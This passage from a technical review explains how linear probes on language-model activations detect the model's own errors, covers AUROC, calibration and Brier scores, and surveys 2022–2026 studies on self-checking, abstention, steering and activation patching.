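# Training Language Models to Act on Their Own Internal Error Signals

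## What does it mean for a language model to act on its own error signal?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece at each step. It can state false things as fluently and confidently as true ones. Since about 2022, researchers have found that the numbers inside a model often differ between its right and wrong answers, and that a small classifier can detect the difference. These numbers then carry an internal error signal, meaning information that predicts whether the model's own answer is wrong. By default, detecting this signal does not change the answer. Several groups have tried to change that by training a model to report what the classifier detects inside it, or by rewarding the model when the classifier scores its output well. Judging how far they succeeded requires distinguishing what the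 model does from what the system around it does.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the path through the stack as a shared channel called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

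The vectors at each layer and token position are the model's activations. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, so a fifty-token answer produces 1,600 vectors, or about 6.5 million numbers. Very little of this has to show in the text. Elhage and colleagues found that converting tokens into vectors and back mostly involves a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to store information. So information about an error could be present in the residual stream, where it can be inspected, and hardly influence the next word.

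A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is an activation vector from one layer and one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. If the probe is meant to detect errors, p is its estimate of the probability that the answer is wrong.

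To train one, researchers need labelled answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, set out the usual procedure: put questions with known answers to the model, let it respond, compare each response with the answer key, and record whether it was right. Each response then supplies one pair, an activation vector h and a label z, with z = 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. (Many papers number the labels the other way round, which only flips the sign of the weights.) The fitting step looks for the w and b that minimise

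−Σ [z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The first part is large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. The second penalises large weights to keep the probe from memorising its training examples. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) use an equivalent formula to probe for a different property, whether a request calls for outside data, computation, or a change to an external system. They fit a separate probe at every layer and keep the layer that does best on validation questions. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

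A linear probe does little more than take a weighted sum of activations, so when it succeeds, the information must already be there in an accessible form. Its success doesn't prove that the model uses the information, or rule out simpler explanations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten features of the visible answer, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), adding hidden states to features of the prompt improved prediction by at most about three percentage points.

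### Measuring the signal

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 25 of them wrong. It asserts all 100 answers alike. A probe flags 20 of them as probable errors, and 15 of those 20 really are wrong. (The figures are invented.)

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the probe flags, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. The probe also flags five correct answers and misses ten wrong ones. Precision and recall both depend on the threshold, the value of p above which the probe flags an answer. With a lower threshold, the probe catches more errors but usually raises more false alarms.

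AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a score ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. In the example, the probe's AUROC is about 0.77 if we only know whether it flagged each answer. The model's own assurance is the same for every answer, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many errors. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built a probe-based monitor for hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported claims, in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The probe that classifies claims reached an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. In live use, with the threshold at 0.7, the monitor had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, so it missed 44% of the hallucinations. Part of the drop in performance comes from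 the harder setting, where a second probe had to find the claims first and the activations came from a model that had been trained further.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the example that out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The paper measures departures from this ideal with the expected calibration error. Predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy is calculated for each bin. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A model that always states 95% confidence and is right 75% of the time has an error of 0.20.

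That model could reduce its calibration error to zero by saying 75% every time, but its stated confidence still wouldn't show which answers to doubt. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and lower is better. Saying 95% throughout scores 0.228, and saying 75% throughout scores 0.188. A model that used the probe's flags to say 25% on the flagged answers and 87.5% on the others would also be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.125, and only this last improvement uses information about individual answers.

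### What acting could consist of

A model can act on its error signal by lowering its stated confidence where the signal points to an error, as it already does with the 25% and 87.5%. It can also abstain, or revise its answer by retracting the claim or replacing it with a better one. These actions differ in what they can achieve, even with the same 20 flags.

| Treatment of the 20 flagged answers | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Withheld |
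|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Lower stated confidence | 75 | 25 (15 of them hedged) | 0 |
| Abstain | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Correct every error and keep the rest | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Only correction adds right answers. It is also the hardest treatment for the model, which needs to have the right answer available as well as a sign that its first answer was wrong. The last row is a best case. The ten errors that the probe missed remain under every treatment, so the probe's recall limits how much any treatment can help.

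When a model abstains, general caution can also be mistaken for use of the error signal. If a model with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones withheld 20 at random, it would drop, on average, 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones. It would make 20 false statements instead of 25, but 60 of its 80 remaining answers would be right, which is still 75%. To show that a model acts on an error signal, an experiment has to find that the model's behaviour changes more on wrong answers than on right ones.

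### Who does the acting

The same table could describe quite different systems, depending on what runs when someone uses the model.

In the first case, a program outside the model reads the probe and deletes the flagged answers, marks them, or sends them to a person. The model itself does not act on the signal, and if the operator switches the probe off, all 100 answers come out as before.

In the second case, the model acts after the program tells it about the signal. The program passes the flag back as text, such as a request to recheck a particular claim, and the model writes a response. Because the probe finds the place to revise and the model only supplies the revision, a model can do well here even if it never rechecks an unflagged answer.

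In the third case, the model hedges, abstains or revises more often where it is wrong, with no probe running and no message sent to it. This is what most people would mean by a model that acts on its own error signal, and it is also the hardest case to establish. A trained model may make fewer errors because it has learned facts or learned to avoid certain claims. That improvement belongs to the model, but it may not involve an error signal.

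Prasad and colleagues combine all three in one project. Their probes monitor the text and select among revisions when the model has drafted several. The model receives each flagged claim in a separate context and is asked to maintain, retract or correct it. The researchers also run the trained model without a monitor to see what has changed in the model itself. A single headline figure for a system like this mixes the three contributions, so a reader has to separate them.

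Some experiments fall between the second and third cases. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, gave Gemma 3 27B its own answer to each trivia question, asked whether that answer was correct, and then asked for a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. This result is closer to the third case because the prompt, though external, was the same for every question and so carried no information about which answers were wrong. The model endorsed 68% of its wrong answers when asked to check them, which gives an idea of the room for improvement.

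### Ways of changing what a model does

Some methods do not change the model's weights. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one a scorer rates highest. If the scorer is a probe, the gain disappears when the probe is removed, so this is an example of the first case. Steering also works while the model runs, usually by adding a vector to its activations.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on inputs paired with the outputs it should give, adjusting the weights to make those outputs more probable. The desired output can be a confidence score from a probe. This is a form of distillation, because the model learns to write out the score that the probe produced.

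Reinforcement learning needs no example outputs. The model, called the policy in this setting, writes its own, and a scorer gives each one a number, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scorer can be a person, a program that checks answers, another language model or a probe. Because the policy learns to raise the score, it can learn to produce false outputs if they score well.

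Neither kind of training determines which of the three cases a method belongs to. A model trained to revise flagged claims still depends on the flags, but one trained with a probe as its scorer can be deployed without the probe, and its behavior then comes from the model alone.

### Early work on probing for truth and error

Much of the current work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They asked models of up to 52 billion parameters to answer questions and then to judge whether each answer was true. The probability a model gave to "true", called P(True), separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models. The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer ("I know"), from the question alone. For each question they sampled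 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". After training on trivia only, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.606 on a test of story completion.

Kadavath and colleagues computed P(IK) from an extra output added to the network and fine-tuned the entire model along with it. Training may therefore have created some of the information that the score reflects, so P(IK) was not quite a probe in the sense used here. They also considered having the model write its confidence as a percentage. Early experiments showed no major gains, and they set the idea aside but said it deserved another look.

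Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to judge whether a sentence was true from a language model's activations, without changing the language model. They used true and false sentences on six topics, training the classifier on five and testing it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% for one language model and 83% for the other. Asking the weaker model directly, with a few examples in the prompt, did little better than chance. On 245 sentences that the weaker model had written, the classifier's accuracy was at most 64%, partly because it labeled too many of them true; a stricter threshold raised accuracy to 71%. Azaria and Mitchell suggested marking the flagged statements for the user, or deleting them and generating new ones. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) reported linear probes that predicted whether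 a model could answer a question before it generated any answer. Their best accuracy exceeded 0.85 in most set-ups, and the paper raised the possibility of using this information during generation.

Orgad and colleagues then showed that how well a probe detects errors depends on which token it reads. For Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia questions, a probe at the last token of the response had an AUROC of 0.71. At the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, it reached 0.85. The same probes transferred poorly between tasks that call for different skills, where they rarely beat a simple score computed from the model's output probabilities. Training a model on a single, general error signal may therefore not work across such tasks.

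In their last experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. Accuracy rose on all the tasks they examined, and by 30 to 40 points on some types of question where the model on its own showed no preference for the right answer. The model had produced the right answer among the 30, but the probe was needed to select it. They offered this as a diagnostic tool rather than a remedy.

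## How much of what a model registers about its errors reaches its behaviour?

The probe in Orgad and colleagues' last experiment could pick out right answers that the model did not favour. Somewhere between the activations and the output, this information stops having an effect. It may be too weak to change the choice of words, or the model may use it only when prompted to check its answer. In 2026 Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind published four papers that trace the signal from the end of an answer to the model's later behaviour.

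### Answering, checking and answering again

In the study already described, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia set, then check each answer and answer again. The model first gave a short answer without reasoning and chose one of ten phrases for its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It then checked the answer in a fresh prompt, giving a verdict of Y or N, and could see that verdict when it answered again. The model always wrote the most probable next token, so random sampling could not explain a better second answer.

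It got 1,764 questions wrong, and most of these errors passed its own check.

| Verdict on its own wrong answer | Answers | Changed on the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (N) | 540 | 528 |
| Correct (Y) | 1,224 | 328 |
| Total | 1,764 | 856 |

By these counts, the model accepted 69% of its errors, one percentage point more than the paper reports. About a third of the 856 changed answers were correct, regardless of the model's verdict. Overall accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points, a net gain of about 267 correct answers, equal to 15% of the original errors.

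The model was clearly using some information about its errors, since it rejected 31% of its wrong answers and only 2% (about 110) of its right ones. About five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. Its weakness was low recall, as it failed to reject the other 69% of its wrong answers.

Part of that weakness comes from the model's threshold for accepting an answer. Kumaran and colleagues summarise the verdicts with d′, which is 0 when verdicts don't separate right answers from wrong ones and rises as they separate them better. Here d′ was 1.67, and the verdicts were strongly biased towards yes. If the evidence for right and wrong answers follows two normal curves of equal width, the usual assumption behind d′, a neutral threshold would reject about 80% of the wrong answers (some 1,400) and 20% of the right ones (some 1,100). This rough calculation suggests that the model could catch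 many more errors only by doubting nearly as many right answers.

The researchers also asked the model to check wrong answers written by GPT-4o, labelled "the candidate's answer" in the prompt. The model accepted 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of the wholly unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own errors in the same set of 1,929 questions. The gap may reflect question difficulty as well as a bias towards its own work, because its own errors come only from questions it had failed, while GPT-4o's wrong answers covered every question, including the many that the model could answer.

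### What the activations after the answer contain

In the checking prompt, a line break comes right after the model's answer, before the request to verify it. Information in these models moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the request. Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on these activations to predict the verdict. At layer 30 of 62, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.986 over all answers and 0.958 among the wrong ones. The best combination of stated confidence and the answer's token probabilities reached only 0.715 among the wrong ones.

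The probe was trained to predict the model's verdict, not whether the answer was right. Its score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, 0.60 with stated confidence, and 0.46 with whether the answer was right. When the model is going to accept an error, the probe usually predicts acceptance, so the 1,224 accepted errors can't all be counted as cases where the probe flagged an error that the model then accepted. The paper concludes that the newline holds more information about the model's accuracy than the model's stated confidence does, but a probe for verdicts can't establish that by itself.

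Some of the model's doubt doesn't show when it accepts a wrong answer with a Y. Among these accepted errors, a probe at the newline predicted which ones the model would change anyway with an AUROC of 0.867, against 0.556 for the outward signals. The probe was much weaker at predicting which errors the model could repair. Among the 856 changed answers, it predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, too low to guide much, while the outward signals were no better than chance at 0.475. The probe's AUROC for repair was 0.679 in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It was above 0.8 for GPT-4o's wrong answers, but in those cases the model had often known the right answer from the start, and the probe may have detected that.

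The newline probe does not simply detect hard questions. The researchers estimated how reliably the model could answer each question by sampling 20 answers, and trained a second probe to predict that estimate. The two probes' weight vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.007, which means they were almost perpendicular. However, the verdict signal depended on the task. A probe trained on trivia fell to 0.587 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, although a probe trained on that test scored 0.934 on trivia.

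A follow-up paper gives more reason to think that the newline reflects the model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's truth. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, and only later choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the newline activations, recorded before the model was offered that choice, predicted the choice with an AUROC of about 0.94. A probe for correctness at the same position levelled off at about 0.66, roughly what stated confidence and token probabilities together could achieve. (*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* raises a similar doubt about how much a probe adds to a model's own output probabilities.)

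Across eight models, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 AUROC on average. Token probabilities showed no such difference. In the four models that answered without a reasoning step, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). A model that learned to report this internal state more faithfully would better convey how firmly it stood by an answer, but its reports might not become much more accurate about whether the answer was correct.

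### First-order and second-order confidence

A model can reject an answer that it chose as the most probable. Kumaran's group explains this with a distinction between first-order and second-order systems, taken from research on human and animal decisions. In a first-order system, the signal that selects the answer also determines the system's confidence in it. Such a system can have low confidence in its answer, but it can't rate another answer higher, because the chosen answer has the highest score by definition. In a second-order system, a partly separate process evaluates the answer once it is complete, much as a person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

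The verdicts fit the second-order account. Among wrong answers, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.48 for predicting which ones the model would reject, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74. If stated confidence reflected only how probable the answer had been, the two should have predicted rejection about equally well.

To test whether the newline activations help to cause the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues used activation patching, which damages a computation and then restores one piece of it. On 1,000 questions, they replaced the vectors for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. This removed the information about which answer was being checked, and d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then copied back one activation vector at a time from the undamaged run. Restoring the newline at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the last token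 of the answer at layer 15 recovered d′ fully, as did restoring the last token of the prompt at layer 35. This order suggests that the evaluation starts at the answer, passes through the newline, and reaches the end of the prompt before the model outputs Y or N.

Restoring the token just after the newline had no effect at any layer, even though a probe could predict the verdict from that token too. Information that lets a probe predict a behaviour may therefore play no part in producing it.

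The newline isn't essential either. When the researchers replaced only its activation with an average, d′ barely changed. Replacing the last answer token's activation at layer 27 lowered d′ to 0.82, and replacing both lowered it to 0.31. The two positions hold overlapping copies of the evaluation, so the model doesn't need the newline's copy as long as the other is intact.

An earlier paper from the group, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), traced stated confidence along a similar route. It tested whether a model works out its confidence when a prompt requests it or has already done so by the end of the answer. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a high- or low-confidence vector at the newline after the answer shifted the stated rating most at layers 21 to 25. Adding the vector at the colon just before the rating had the largest effect at layers 30 to 35. Kumaran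 and colleagues also copied the newline activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, which lowered the stated confidence even though the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two questions with equal confidence had no such directional effect.

They then blocked particular routes between tokens, using a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Cutting the colon off from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, but cutting it off from the newline changed about 21%. The rating therefore draws on an evaluation that the model has already stored. With a longer prompt, cutting off the newline had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the many tokens in between.

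The stored evaluation also contains more information than the token probabilities. Activations at the newline explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. Steering the model just before it began its answer had no effect on the rating, which also suggests that the evaluation comes after the answer.

### Confidence already guides the choice to answer

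A model might store an evaluation of its answer but not use it until someone asks. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* with 1,000 four-option factual questions. They recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option, then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They warned the models that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

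Without the fifth option, GPT-4o gave 637 right answers and 363 wrong ones. With it, the model gave 300 right answers and 134 wrong ones, and withheld 566. Accuracy among the answers it gave rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. Withholding 566 answers at random would have left about 276 right and 158 wrong, so the model's choices were only modestly better than chance. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would skip, with about ten times the effect of question difficulty or wording.

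To test whether internal confidence causally affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B's activations. They averaged the activations over 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones, all answered correctly, and used the difference as a steering vector. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. At the strongest settings, steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. A statistical breakdown attributed about two thirds of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real options, and about a quarter to a change in how much confidence the model required before answering.

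These models acted on internal confidence with no probe running and no message about which answers were doubtful. That is close to the unaided case, although the prompt had to offer the option of abstaining. But Gemma's confidence was only weakly related to whether its answers were right. It answered only a third of the questions under low-confidence steering and got 59.2% of those right, compared with 93% answered and 53.7% right under high-confidence steering. Withholding most of its answers improved accuracy by less than six points. A probe on the activations just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, and the output probabilities did so at 0.62, so Gemma had little more information about its errors to act on for these questions.

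A model can also go wrong in how it turns confidence into action. In another part of the study, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a given percentage. According to a model fitted to its choices, GPT-4o would abstain half the time when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, even though its confidence was well above the threshold. The researchers interpret this as built-in caution, as if GPT-4o treated errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions.

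### Forecasts with the right order on the wrong scale

A model's stated confidence can also be too high even when it ranks the model's answers as well as a probe does. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events from retrieved articles. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a probability that the answer is correct. They trained probes on its activations to predict whether the answer was correct, and did the same for two general GLM models.

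| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probe halved the forecaster's calibration error but did not rank its answers any better. The model already stated lower probabilities for its more doubtful forecasts, but its probabilities were too high. When it stated 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 0.75, it was right 44% of the time. A fixed table that converted 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44 would remove much of this error without reading any activations.

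The GLM models also show a gap in ranking. Some responses revealed the answer or a probability partway through the reasoning, which the probe could have picked up. After removing these responses, Sarfati and colleagues still found a clear advantage for the probe of 0.110 AUROC in GLM-4.5-Air. In GLM-4.7-Flash the advantage was 0.055, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

They also tested Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, where a probe scored 0.894 at ranking answers and token probabilities scored 0.752. The difference was smaller in a version of the model trained for both correct answers and calibrated confidence, where the scores were 0.929 and 0.865. In that version, stated confidence corrected after the fact had a lower calibration error than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143.

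The forecaster's signal also appears earlier than the one in the trivia experiments. Probes at the end of the prompt reached about 0.76 before the model had written any reasoning or answer. The model was right on at least 86% of questions when the retrieved articles contained the answer and on about 30% when they didn't. Much of the probes' success may therefore come from detecting whether the answer was in the prompt. That is useful for judging a forecast, but it differs from noticing a mistake in an answer already given.

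### Errors that models detect and leave unmentioned

Some internal signals are much stronger than these but still have no visible effect. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) gave small open models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced one of the model's earlier replies with a wrong one. Linear probes detected the planted errors with AUROCs above 0.98. The four models that answered without extended reasoning never hedged in 258 responses each.

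Yet the same probes could not predict whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without a planted error, and planting one lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Planted errors are probably also easier to detect than a model's own, because a planted reply can clash with what the model would have written, while its own error was the reply to which it gave the highest probability.

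Unsolvable problems allow a cleaner comparison between what a probe can detect and how the model responds. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) used 313 mathematics problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by removing a necessary fact or adding a contradiction. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was unsolvable and another to predict whether the model's response treated it as unsolvable. One problem asked for the number of licence plates with two different letters, but added that the two letters must be the same. The first probe correctly classified it as unsolvable. The second predicted that the model would treat it as solvable, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170.

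In seven models, the cosine similarity between the two probe directions ranged from 0.255 to 0.647. Miao and Ungar report that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence are nearly perpendicular, an even sharper separation. When Xiros and colleagues then told the models that a problem was very likely unsolvable, the models invented fewer solutions. On unsolvable problems in Gemma 4 31B, this warning flipped only the response probe's reading in 55.2% of cases and only the solvability probe's reading in 8.4%. They concluded that the warning mainly changed what the model expressed and had little effect on its internal assessment.

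The design of the probes partly explains this contrast. The response probe reads activations from the response, and its label describes that response, so the probe should shift whenever the response does. The solvability label describes the problem and stays the same under any prompt. Imprecise estimates of two directions also tend to lower the similarity between them, and in Llama 3.1 8B, where the similarity was lowest, the solvability probe had an AUROC of only 0.655.

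Steering tests whether these directions influence the response. In Qwen3 4B, pushing the activations along both directions made the model abstain more often on unsolvable problems, but at high strengths it also raised abstention on solvable ones from about 1% to 60–80%. Applying the push only at tokens where the solvability probe gave a probability above 0.5 avoided most of that increase. In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, the push moved the activations as intended, but the abstention rate did not measurably change at any strength.

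## When a probe beats the answer, did the model really know?

Researchers train a probe with an answer key that the language model never sees. If the probe succeeds, someone with the key can learn to predict the model's errors from its activations, so the information is decodable. The model uses that information only if its output would change without it, and the patching experiments showed that this isn't always the case. A more basic doubt is whether the decodable information is about the model's errors at all.

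Suppose a model answers 100 questions about films and gets 90 right, then answers 100 about chemistry and gets 30 right. Its activations will reflect the topic, and a probe that detected only the topic would score every chemistry answer as a likely error and every film answer as likely correct. Its AUROC would be 0.81, but it couldn't distinguish a wrong chemistry answer from a right one. A model trained to report this score would learn to report less confidence about chemistry, which is useful, but it would not learn to detect individual mistakes.

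Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode the truthfulness of what they write. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge. When a false answer draws on recalled knowledge, its activations largely overlap with those of true answers, and the usual detectors fail. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives a reason to expect this. A model's own computation determines whether it refuses or makes something up, so its late activations must contain that decision. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, so the model need not represent correctness. On the most obscure questions in that study, predictions of correctness from activations were 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best predictions from prompt features, a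 difference within the noise.

Another way to test a probe is to compare it with one trained on a different model's activations. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, gave three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the same questions, and trained probes to predict one model's success from another's activations. In mathematics these probes did as well as those trained on the model's own activations, and on factual questions they did about as well for two of the three models. But the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so a probe could also do well by detecting a private signal of the other model's own success or failure. The researchers therefore compared the probes on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Probes trained on a model's own activations then had an advantage of about 5% on facts and none in mathematics. All the probes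 used activations from the end of the question, so the result leaves open whether a more private signal forms once the model has answered.

### What a reader could tell from the text

Even a signal specific to one answer may be obvious to anyone who reads the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tested this by having small models write the conclusions of logical arguments. With labels from a keyword program, a baseline using ten visible features reached an AUROC of 0.870, and the probe reached 0.856. With labels from two language-model judges, the baseline clearly beat the probe for a 4B model, by 0.947 to 0.818 under a strict standard and 0.970 to 0.837 under a lenient one. Adding the activations to the visible features did not help. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-conclusions, which are easy to spot.

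The labels mattered because the keyword program partly measured the form of the answer. A longer answer has more chances to include the expected words, so anything that tracks length will seem to predict correctness. This false signal persisted when the researchers tested the probes on new material, a check that many studies rely on. Under the judges' strict standard, the share of answers counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, which leaves few correct answers to learn from. A stronger model that wrote polished but wrong conclusions would also give a reader fewer clues about which answers were correct.

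Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 reasoning through difficult mathematics, where their errors are harder to see. They decided in advance to credit a probe with using hidden information only if it beat the best baseline without activations by at least 0.05 AUROC. Their correctness probe reached 0.81 for both models. A baseline using eleven features of the text, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe missed the margin, although adding its score to the text features improved prediction.

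How much a probe appears to add depends on what it is compared with. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. The probe read the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response. Its AUROC was about 0.76, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of those tokens and 0.641 for a simple classifier based on word counts. Language models fine-tuned to read the same text were stronger baselines, and the probe had no clear advantage over them across questions. Some signal remained when the study compared two answers to the same question, and question difficulty cannot explain that signal.

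*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports one of the larger advantages for a probe. Before the model had written any code, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the code would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for a prediction based on prompt length. But prompt length is a crude measure of a programming task's difficulty, and a predictor that judged difficulty from the task's content might close much of that gap.

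### A verdict lost at the threshold

A one-word answer gives a reader almost no information. In its main experiment, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* gave models premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. Qwen3 0.6B answered YES every time, so it scored exactly 50%. A probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for argument structures absent from its training data.

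It would be easy to conclude that the model knew the answer and failed to give it. But a model also computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the difference between two of these scores determines its choice here:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

The model answers YES if the margin m is above 0. For the 0.6B model, m was above 0 on every trial, by 4.6 standard deviations on average, but it tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Most of the information about validity had therefore reached the output, but a threshold of 0 was too low to separate valid conclusions from invalid ones. Raising the threshold to about 2.9, a value fitted on other argument structures, brought accuracy to 81.0%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt centred the margins on 0 and raised accuracy to 81.4%.

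| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin m | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of m with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model lost accuracy for a mundane reason: 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO.

Some of the probe's success also came from the candidate sentence alone. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, because adding a "not" to a sentence often makes it less plausible. For conclusions that kept the same words but swapped their roles, a probe reached only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the 0.6B model must have been comparing those conclusions with the premises.

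The probe outperformed the margin in a few settings. Its advantage was 0.077 AUROC in the 0.6B model and about 0.01 in the larger ones. The probe gave the right verdict on 52 of the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong. Its largest advantage came from a task in which an ant makes several moves on a grid and the 0.6B model judges whether it ends at a stated position. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone gave no clue. For paths of two or three moves, the probe scored 0.704 and the margin 0.587. For four to six moves, both were close to chance, which suggests that the model had not worked out the answer.

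A wide gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's doesn't show which of these problems is present. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of about 0.97 on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, while the model's own answers were right about half the time. It attributes the wrong answers to the model relying on common sense. A misplaced threshold can also produce 50% accuracy, and in that case adjusting the threshold, a single number, would help more than training on a probe.

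### Detecting a planted error and predicting a failure

A probe's success at one task can also be mistaken for success at another. Goel and colleagues built their planted-error test from 500 arithmetic problems, which gave 500 clean traces and 900 corrupted ones. The planted value could be off by one, use the wrong operation or unit, be ten times too large, or replace a percentage with its remainder (30% for 70%). Later steps carried the wrong value forward. The table gives the results for the five model variants. Its last column gives the best result from several measures that use the model's token probabilities to detect the planted error.

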